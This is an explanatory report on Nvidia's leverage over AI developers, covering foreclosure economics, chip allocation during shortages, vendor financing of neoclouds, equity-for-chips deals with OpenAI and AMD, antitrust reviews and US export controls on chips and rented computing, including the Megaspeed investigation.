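Large buyers usually negotiate privately instead of paying a list price. Suppose the supplier offers each of two buyers a fixed number of chips for a lump sum, and neither buyer can see the other's contract. The industry can earn at most 2,500, by selling 50 units at 50 each. The supplier could try to collect all of it by selling each buyer 25 chips for 1,250.

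Once one buyer has agreed to pay 1,250 for 25 chips, the supplier can make more money by secretly selling the other buyer 37.5 chips instead of 25. The price to users falls to 37.5, and the favoured buyer takes in 1,406 instead of 1,250, which the supplier can collect through a higher fee. The first buyer takes in only 938, less than it paid, so it would foresee this and refuse the original offer. The supplier stops gaining from extra sales only when each buyer already has 33.3 chips. The price is then 33.3 and total profit is 2,222, all of which goes to the supplier.

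Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, credit this result to Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*. They compare the supplier to a patent holder who cannot stop selling licences. Nobody will pay much for a licence if the owner may sell another one to a competitor tomorrow. The more buyers there are, the worse the problem becomes:

| Competing buyers | Profit with one wholesale price | Price to users | Profit with secret lump sums | Price to users |
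|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 75 | 2,500 | 50 |
| 2 | 1,667 | 67 | 2,222 | 33 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 60 | 1,600 | 20 |

When contracts are secret, the supplier does best by selling to only one buyer. It can sign an exclusive contract with one company, or buy one and refuse to supply the other, and either restores the full 2,500. Hart and Tirole think ownership is more reliable, because a buyer with an exclusive contract may be unable to check what the supplier ships to others or to stop a third party from reselling. A supplier that owns a buyer has no incentive to cheat it, since every chip sold to an outsider lowers the profit of the company it owns.

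Owning a small part of a buyer has much less effect. If the supplier held a tenth of the company that bought 25 chips, it would still want to sell the other company 36.25 chips, compared with 37.5 if it held no stake. Nvidia mostly holds minority stakes in AI companies, so by themselves these stakes give it little reason to refuse to sell to those companies' competitors.

The result also relies on strong assumptions. The supplier has no rivals, makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and can produce as many chips as it likes. The buyers sell identical services, and a buyer that receives an unexpected offer assumes the other buyer's terms are unchanged. If the buyers could see each other's contracts, the supplier could earn 2,500 while serving both. Rey and Tirole conclude that a law requiring equal terms for all buyers may raise prices, because it stops the supplier from making the extra secret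 sale.

Hart and Tirole argue that a monopolist may be unable to collect its monopoly profit without excluding a buyer. They were answering some Chicago School economists, who had argued that a monopolist never needs to exclude anyone because there is only one monopoly profit and the monopolist can collect it through its own price. But if a rival can supply the excluded buyer, the supplier gains nothing by refusing to sell. It does better by selling that buyer what the rival would have sold, at a slightly lower price.

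A shortage changes the result too. A supplier that had only 50 chips could not oversell, so it could earn 2,500 from two buyers even with secret contracts. So while chips are scarce, Nvidia does not need an exclusive customer to keep prices up. But Hart and Tirole find that a shortage also creates a risk that a supplier and a buyer may merge so that the scarce goods go to that buyer. Other buyers may then leave the market, and a rival supplier that has lost its customers may stop investing.

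### Nvidia's customers in its accounts

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, about double the year before. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), the largest cloud and internet companies, which Nvidia calls hyperscale customers, spent $60.1 billion, up 71 percent. Neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses spent $47.5 billion, up 195 percent.

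Nvidia's sales depend less on the largest companies than they did a year earlier. The smaller customers' share of data centre sales rose from about 31 percent to 44 percent over that year, although it had slipped from 45 percent in the previous quarter, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026).

The accounts also give the shares of revenue from Nvidia's biggest direct customers, without naming them. In the latest quarter, three of them accounted for 14, 11 and 11 percent. In the six months before that, the top three accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). The top two's combined share was 31 percent, down from 35 percent a year earlier. OKDiario's *NVIDIA se pone bajo la lupa* (2026) compares that 35 percent for two customers with the later total of 44 percent for three.

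These figures are weak evidence of who ends up using the chips. A direct customer may assemble servers for many other companies, and several direct customers may supply the same AI developer. Neoclouds can make the market look more dispersed than it is. CoreWeave, one of the largest, got 62 percent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, according to its IPO filings.

In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) claimed that "one lab alone was driving the buildout" a year earlier, but that several leading developers were now expanding at once. Nvidia has an obvious interest in telling investors this, since a supplier with one important customer is a risky investment. But the claim is consistent with the rapid growth in sales to customers other than the largest companies, and the single-price example implies that a supplier would want several developers to expand rather than one.

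### Choosing who gets scarce chips

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then also its interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that demand for its chips still exceeded supply, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. Rental prices also suggest a shortage. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports her saying that some customers renewing multi-year rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate.

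That increase goes to whoever owns the chips. When Nvidia sells chips for less than buyers would pay, its choice of buyers also determines who gets the windfall. A developer that receives its order six months before a competitor has a further advantage because it can train its next model sooner.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to customers whose data centres were not ready. This rule is sensible because it keeps chips from sitting unused, but it favours customers that already have land, electricity and money. Nvidia now helps some of its customers get these things, so besides choosing who receives chips, it can also influence which customers are ready for them.

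During the 2023 shortage, CoreWeave got large numbers of Nvidia's best chips while Amazon, Google and Microsoft were developing their own chips. Many observers thought Nvidia was deliberately building up a customer that would not become a competitor. CoreWeave may also have got the chips because it was ready to build quickly, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each reason mattered.

Nvidia could also use a shortage to punish buyers who deal with its rivals. In 2024 Jonathan Ross, who ran the rival chip company Groq, told The Wall Street Journal that customers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to a competitor. Nvidia denied doing this. The fear could deter buyers even if Nvidia never threatened anyone, because a buyer cannot easily tell a punishment from an ordinary delay. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross, reportedly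 for a total of $20 billion.

### Helping neoclouds pay

Kress said Nvidia supports neoclouds and AI developers because many are growing faster than their finances allow. A bank may hesitate to lend billions to a young company with one or two large customers. Nvidia can reassure the bank by buying the company's shares, promising to rent its unsold capacity, or guaranteeing a payment. This is vendor financing, in which a supplier helps a customer buy its products, as Texaco did for Franco.

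Nvidia's support for CoreWeave, for example, has accumulated since 2023. Nvidia invested $100 million that year and bought more shares when CoreWeave went public in March 2025. That September it agreed to pay, through April 2032, for any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, in an arrangement initially worth $6.3 billion. In January 2026 it bought another $2 billion of shares at $87.20 each. The money was meant to help CoreWeave acquire land and power for data centres that would use Nvidia's chips.

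By October 2026 Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds had fallen to $32 billion, from $36 billion three months earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Many of these commitments depend on the neocloud first finding other financing and installing the equipment, and Nvidia can reduce or cancel some of them if the neocloud doesn't.

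The article quotes the analyst Daniel Newman, who regards neoclouds as Nvidia's biggest sustained bet on large customers that will not design competing chips. Hart and Tirole describe a similar motive. In one version of their model, a supplier merges with a buyer so that the buyer stops purchasing from the supplier's competitors. At first this harms only rival suppliers, not other buyers. But if a rival gives up, the remaining supplier can start refusing to supply the other buyers.

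Nvidia's financing has so far tended to spread computing power among more companies while making those companies more dependent on Nvidia. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, which compete with one another. A supplier trying to make one developer dominant would not normally finance that developer's rivals.

### Shares for chips at OpenAI and AMD

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The money would arrive in stages as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, an average of $10 billion per gigawatt. Huang had recently said that a gigawatt of data centres brought Nvidia about $35 billion in sales. OpenAI would therefore have received nearly 30 percent of the systems' price back as an investment, and Nvidia would have received OpenAI shares.

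The companies did not complete that deal. In February 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion in a funding round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion when it closed. At that valuation, the investment would give Nvidia about 3.5 percent of OpenAI. It did not depend on installing chips gigawatt by gigawatt.

Deals like these can look better for the supplier than they are. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia keeps about 75 percent of its revenue after production costs, so the chips cost it only about $2.5 billion to supply. But in a shortage another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for them, so Nvidia has in effect paid the full $10 billion for its shares in the developer. Those shares are cheap only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold, and in that case the shares would probably be worth less too.

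Nvidia's largest exposure to OpenAI now comes from a guarantee. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee OpenAI's 20-year leases on nine buildings in Ohio with about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, so it may have to pay if OpenAI does not. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that this could cost Nvidia up to $105 billion, out of a maximum of $118 billion for all its guarantees. The guarantee for each building begins only when the building is ready, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, and the exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia has not yet had to pay anything on its guarantees.

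In return, the buildings will contain only Nvidia's equipment, with some exceptions. The chips will need replacing several times in 20 years, so this condition may shut AMD and other chip designers out of a very large site for a long time. The condition does not stop Nvidia from supplying OpenAI's competitors.

The $105 billion is about 1.6 times Nvidia's net profit in the latest quarter, so Nvidia could probably survive having to pay. But OpenAI would be most likely to miss its rent if demand for AI had collapsed, and Nvidia's chip sales would then be falling too.

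AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors, offered OpenAI a stake in AMD instead of investing in OpenAI. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD granted it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI can use the warrants in stages as it installs the chips, but only if AMD's share price also reaches certain targets, the last of which is $600. The first stage depends on installing the first gigawatt, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026.

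If AMD's shares reached $600 and OpenAI met every condition, the warrants would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt. This is a very large discount, but it would come from diluting AMD's shareholders, and only after their shares had risen a great deal. The discount made sense for AMD because OpenAI's order would persuade other customers that AMD's chips were a serious alternative to Nvidia's.

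### Who gains control and who carries the risk

None of these arrangements clearly lets a chip supplier run an AI developer. Reuters reported in 2025 that Nvidia would receive non-voting shares under its original plan with OpenAI. Even with votes, a stake of about 3.5 percent would give Nvidia little influence. The shares Nvidia bought in CoreWeave have one vote each, while the founders hold shares with ten. Nvidia can lose a lot of money on both companies but cannot choose their managers.

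AMD's warrants could give OpenAI, its customer, some formal power over the company. If OpenAI exercised all of them and kept the shares, it would become one of AMD's largest shareholders, with a tenth of the votes, and could vote on AMD's directors. That would still fall far short of control, and OpenAI might prefer to sell the shares to pay for the chips.

Nvidia's practical influence comes from the conditions it attaches to its support and from its customers' need for more support. A neocloud that depends on Nvidia for chips, for a promise to rent its spare capacity and for its lenders' confidence will hesitate to buy from AMD, even if no contract forbids it. Nvidia could also press a neocloud to serve one developer before another. There is little public evidence that it has done so, but most of the contracts are private.

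Nvidia also depends on the borrowers. If it guarantees a customer's rent and then cuts off that customer's chips, the customer might be unable to pay, and Nvidia would have to pay the rent itself. Large guarantees therefore make Nvidia's threats to cut off supply less believable.

### The purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, for $12.93bn. It promised that others would keep their access (The Next Web, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*). In November Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026) still described an agreement to buy the company.

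Hugging Face helps developers find models and the software to run them. As its owner, Nvidia could make models that work well on Nvidia chips easier to find, or give less support to software for other chips. Owning Hugging Face does not give Nvidia the kind of exclusive customer that Hart and Tirole analyse, because Hugging Face is not an important buyer of chips.

Rey and Tirole describe a similar concern about the computer systems that travel agents once used to book flights. Major airlines owned these systems, and smaller airlines complained of high prices and poor placement. Most agents did not look far down the screen, so a poorly placed airline lost customers even though its flights were still listed. In 1984 US regulators tried to impose equal access in price and quality without making the major airlines sell the systems.

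Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open is more convincing for simple downloads, which anyone can test, than for rankings and technical support. Nvidia also has a reason to keep the promise, because developers could move their models to another site if Hugging Face became less useful. Breaking it would matter much more if that other site also belonged to a chip supplier.

### Cloud providers that compete with their customers

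Google, Amazon and Microsoft have a more direct conflict of interest than Nvidia because they rent computing to AI developers and also sell their own AI models and services. If Google has 10,000 spare chips, it can rent them to Anthropic or use them to improve Gemini, its own family of models. Renting them brings in revenue but may help Anthropic take customers from Gemini.

Google and Amazon have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A cloud provider that owns part of a competitor loses less when that competitor succeeds. The stake makes the provider more willing to supply that developer, but no more willing to supply others.

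Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI shows how a developer can stop depending on a single supplier. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when the companies replaced exclusivity with a right for Microsoft to match other providers' offers of new capacity. In October Microsoft gave up that right, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI then signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. OpenAI needed more computing than Microsoft wanted to build, and it was valuable enough for other providers to compete for its business.

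Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. If one of these suppliers refused it new capacity, Anthropic could order more from the others, although moving software between different chips takes time. This is close to Hart and Tirole's case in which a supplier gains nothing by refusing a competitor because another supplier will serve it. A small developer that has written all its software for one cloud is in a much weaker position, especially during a shortage.

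A supplier can also lose business because of this conflict of interest. Rey and Tirole discuss why AT&T separated its equipment business from its telephone business in 1995. Regional telephone companies bought AT&T's equipment but were about to compete with its telephone service, and they might have bought elsewhere because they feared AT&T would favour itself. Nvidia benefits from a similar fear about Google's chips. A developer that competes with Gemini may prefer to depend on a supplier that does not sell a leading AI assistant.

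Nvidia is not completely neutral, however, because it also develops AI models. Its agreements for cloud services and data centre leases, which rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in the latest quarter, supply computing for its own research, including work on models, chip design and software for self-driving cars. If its models began to compete seriously with its customers', Nvidia would face the same choice as Google over who gets scarce chips.

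### What competition authorities have done

The clearest intervention against Nvidia was a lawsuit to stop it from buying a company that supplied its rivals. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company whose processor designs many chipmakers use, for $40 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm to weaken competitors and would learn their confidential plans. Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later.

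Investigations of Nvidia's existing business have produced less. French competition officials searched its offices in 2023, and Reuters reported the next year that they were preparing charges, but they had published no decision by the end of 2025. The US Justice Department looked into complaints that Nvidia penalised customers who also bought other companies' chips, but it had brought no case by then either.

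China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, the regulator had required Nvidia to keep supplying China on fair and equal terms. US export rules later stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips there. The finding may reflect the dispute between the two governments as much as Nvidia's treatment of its customers.

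Authorities have also examined the cloud providers' partnerships with AI developers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that it could not review Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic as mergers. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, because Microsoft had significant influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. In these cases the authority decided only whether it had jurisdiction, not whether the partnerships were harmful.

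FTC staff published a more detailed study of the same three partnerships in January 2025. They found that the cloud providers had gained rights to consultation, some control and some exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. They warned that the partnerships could make it expensive for developers to change providers and could give the providers sensitive information about competitors. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

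Merger law works best when one company buys another outright. It works less well when a supplier gains influence through a guarantee, a minority stake or a promise of future chips, because each contract on its own may fall short of a purchase. The authorities would have a stronger legal basis for reviewing the Hugging Face deal, which is an ordinary acquisition.

### Whether buyers with their own chips have the upper hand

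Nvidia's largest customers may be too strong for it to favour or punish. Google now sells its own AI chips, called TPUs, to other companies, which contributed to a 103 percent increase in its cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon and Microsoft also have their own chips. OKDiario reports that three customers owed about half of the money due to Nvidia in July 2026. If two or three of them delayed their new data centres at the same time, it would hurt Nvidia immediately.

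A buyer's own chips can limit Nvidia's price even if the buyer rarely uses them. In the example with one wholesale price and two buyers, suppose each buyer could make an equally good chip for 30. The supplier would have to lower its price from 50 to 30, and its profit would fall from 1,667 to 1,400, although it would still make every sale. Users would pay 53 instead of 67.

Nvidia's profits suggest that this pressure is still limited. It kept 74.8 percent of its revenue after production costs in the latest quarter, although it expects 71 to 72 percent in the next one as it ships more of its new Rubin systems. Google and Microsoft run those systems in their clouds despite having their own chips. Many of their customers have software written for Nvidia's chips and would rent elsewhere if these clouds did not offer them. The investor Lior Prosor told Observer that Nvidia might lose some of the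 market for running finished models, where switching chips is usually easier than in training.

The objection is strongest for Google and much weaker for most other buyers. Observer notes that some of Nvidia's customers have an alternative, while others need its financial backing to buy its equipment. A neocloud cannot threaten to design its own chip if it cannot borrow money without Nvidia's help. Nvidia therefore has the least leverage over the companies that are already most powerful. Supporting smaller companies may limit the most powerful ones more than refusing to sell to them would.

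Companies that design their own chips need the same scarce memory and packaging as Nvidia. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and production capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, and the latest increase was mainly to secure several years of memory. Nvidia needs the memory for its own chips, and there is no public evidence that these purchases have left Google or Amazon short. A new chip designer without Google's or Amazon's money would find it much harder to compete for what remains.

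## US export controls on chips and rented computing, 2022 to 2026

The US government limits which foreign customers Nvidia can choose to sell to through export controls, laws that require a licence to send listed goods to certain places, buyers or uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Until November 2026, its rules on AI chips mostly covered the chips themselves rather than remote use of them, so a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent the same ones in Malaysia.

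### Licences for chips, 2022 to 2025

The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced AI chips and computers that contain them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). They also restricted chipmaking equipment, because the Bureau wanted to stop China from both buying advanced chips and making its own.

The 2022 rules applied to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800. In 2023, BIS replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density (computing power relative to a chip's area), according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop companies there from passing chips on to China.

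The rules measure computing power as total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Eighteen allies were largely exempt. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, remained almost completely cut off, and most others faced national caps. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exemption for orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per recipient, about 1,700 H100s. The rule also controlled exports of the weights (the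 numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The earlier controls stayed in force, including the licence requirement for chips going to any company with a Chinese parent, according to Mondaq.

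### Chips for China in return for a share of the revenue

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits, with a TPP of about 2,400, or 15 percent of the H100's. China provided 13 percent of Nvidia's sales in 2024 (Gan and Goldman, 2025, *China says Nvidia violated anti-monopoly laws, significantly escalating trade tensions with US*). The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, then agreed in August to license them if Nvidia paid the government 15 percent of the revenue.

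By then the Chinese government also had doubts about the chips. A social media account linked to state media called them a security risk, and officials discouraged companies from buying them. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the three months to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the ban began. The US government's 15 percent share of that $50 million would be about $7.5 million, a trivial sum for both Nvidia and the US government.

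In December 2025 President Trump offered to allow sales of the much stronger H200 to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. In January 2026 BIS set the conditions, which included testing by a US laboratory and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. But China had again not approved the imports. Nvidia said in February that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s, but that Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let them in.

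Within eight months, the US government refused to let China buy a chip with a TPP of 2,400 and then offered it one with a TPP of 15,800. The two decisions are hard to explain together as security policy and make more sense as moves in a trade negotiation.

### Renting as a way around the controls

BIS had long advised companies that renting out computing was not an export, because the provider did not ship or transmit anything to the customer. Chinese companies made use of this. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other clouds. He also said that Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of this capacity, he said, was for Chinese companies.

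In November 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

For the United States, one advantage of renting computing to Chinese companies over selling them chips is that a cloud provider can cut off access at once. But this helps only if the provider knows who its customers are and has a reason to cut them off.

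### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released a new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its main requirement, according to the National Law Review (2026), is that a supplier must have a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

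It takes roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 total processing performance (TPP) each, to reach the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. It takes about 330 of the newer B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small. Running at 40 percent of its top speed on 8-bit numbers, it would need more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training compute the AI Diffusion Rule used to identify the most advanced models. The rule therefore affects many customers who could not train a leading model on what they rent. The low threshold makes it harder for a company to accumulate a large amount of computing by renting from several unconnected providers.

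Suppose a supplier ships 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Finland. If it knows that a Chinese company will rent 500 of them, those chips total 7.9 million TPP and the new rule does not require a licence. If it knows the company will rent 800, they total about 12.7 million TPP and the supplier needs a licence. Renting 400 in Finland and 400 in Sweden would not avoid the requirement if the two data centres were linked, meaning they shared resources and workloads as a single system. A digital link is enough, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

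The supplier also has to consider its customer's customers. If a Finnish AI company rents the 800 chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the rule still applies. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also applies if the Finnish company only supplies the Chinese company with models.

It is less clear whether a data centre should add together the access it gives to several restricted customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which suggests that it should. Katten advises data centres to keep a separate total for each customer group. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold if counted together, but not if counted separately.

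### What suppliers and data centres must do

Under US export rules, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not say, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Not asking protected the gas sellers acquitted after the Second World War, but this rule removes much of that benefit.

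When a shipment needs no licence, the supplier must warn the buyer that the buyer will need one if it later serves restricted companies above the threshold. If the Finnish data centre signs such a customer a year later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, even though they have not moved, and whoever then holds the chips must get the licence.

Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS considers these applications case by case. It also announced that its older rules had always required a licence when a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. It urged companies that had broken those rules to report themselves.

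BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products a shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. A system that also generates text, images or software does not qualify. The supplier must report any exempt arrangement. Katten warns that the rule's introduction contradicts this exemption by requiring such data centres to get a licence after 90 days.

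The rule does not exempt American cloud companies' foreign data centres, according to WilmerHale. But it covers exports and later transfers abroad, so it does not appear to affect a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because BIS considers diversion more likely there. Suppliers do not need a licence for recipients with a US headquarters or parent, as long as they report each month what they shipped and to whom. For other recipients, BIS will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials.

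### Whether the law permits the rule

Lawyers disagree about whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority, covers rented computing. BIS's earlier advice implied that it did not. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the law to cloud computing. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, according to Head Topics' *Trump administration restricts remote access to US AI chips*. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law.

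BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That description is persuasive when a supplier ships chips knowing how the buyer will use them, because export controls have long depended on a product's end use. But it is less persuasive when a data centre already owns the chips and is only taking on a new customer, because BIS then has to treat a rental contract as a transfer. WilmerHale says the rule also does not identify which prohibition existing services would violate after the 90 days. A court could therefore uphold the controls on shipments and reject those on services.

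### Megaspeed and what Nvidia knew

Companies can get restricted chips through an intermediary in a country where the chips may be sold. The intermediary may smuggle the chips into China, or it may install them locally and rent them to Chinese companies, which was often legal before November 2026. The two kinds of sale can look the same to Nvidia.

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* describes the company as a former spin-off of a Chinese games company. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* sets out the timeline of the investigation that the Commerce and Justice Departments published on 17 November 2026. Commerce began investigating in 2024, after it detected suspicious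 activity through its own monitoring. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

No one has proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The departments have not announced charges against the company or Alice Huang. The 17 people charged with chip smuggling under the Trump administration were charged in six other investigations. Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

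Nvidia's ban may not have stopped Megaspeed from getting chips. Chris McGuire, a China expert who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after the ban, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative opinion site RedState. He also asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The departments addressed neither point in their statement. If McGuire is right, Nvidia had the same difficulty as Polaroid, which banned sales to the South African government but whose film still reached it through a distributor.

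Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia knew its client and had been selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies", according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). In Nvidia's favour, it stopped selling about a month after investigators asked for its records. But Megaspeed's Chinese origins gave Nvidia a reason to investigate earlier. If Nvidia acted only because the government asked questions, its own checks had little effect.

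Commerce took much longer than Nvidia to act. It added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, so they need a licence to receive US exports and will probably not get one. Bessent said four agencies had wanted this for months. McGuire objected that the listing lacked the usual footnote extending it to foreign-made goods, which matters because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip was now illegal, wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS is probably right about advanced chips, because a separate worldwide rule already covers them, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains.

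### The Senate hearing of 3 December 2026

The case attracted wide attention in November 2026 because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the suspicion groundless, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump intervened.

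He then testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them to China, and said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. He said that smuggling was too complex for any company to stop alone, and that Nvidia would require customers to use software that tracks its chips.

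Huang's denial concerns what Nvidia believed, but the legal test is broader. The export rules treat a seller as knowing about diversion if it is aware that diversion is highly probable, even if it hopes or assumes that the customer is honest. Investigators will therefore want to know what warnings Nvidia received and who inside the company saw them.

Senators from both parties were hostile to Huang. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to justify selling chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Two days earlier, Huang had spent nearly 12 hours with two House committees in private. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs one of the committees, accused him of "willful blindness" and said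 he had often answered that he did not know or did not recall.

Mast also said Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, had contradicted Huang the next day, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies at public Senate hearing*. Outsiders cannot check this without a transcript of the closed sessions. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas, but a person familiar with the investigation told KIOS that the department does not regard the company as a target.

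The new controls have not obviously hurt Nvidia's business. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that week that they had not changed its growth plans, according to 444's *Az Nvidia szerint minden a terveknek megfelelően megy* (2026). While the shortage lasts, a chip that Nvidia may not send to one customer can go to another, so the controls mainly affect who gets the chips.

### The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5

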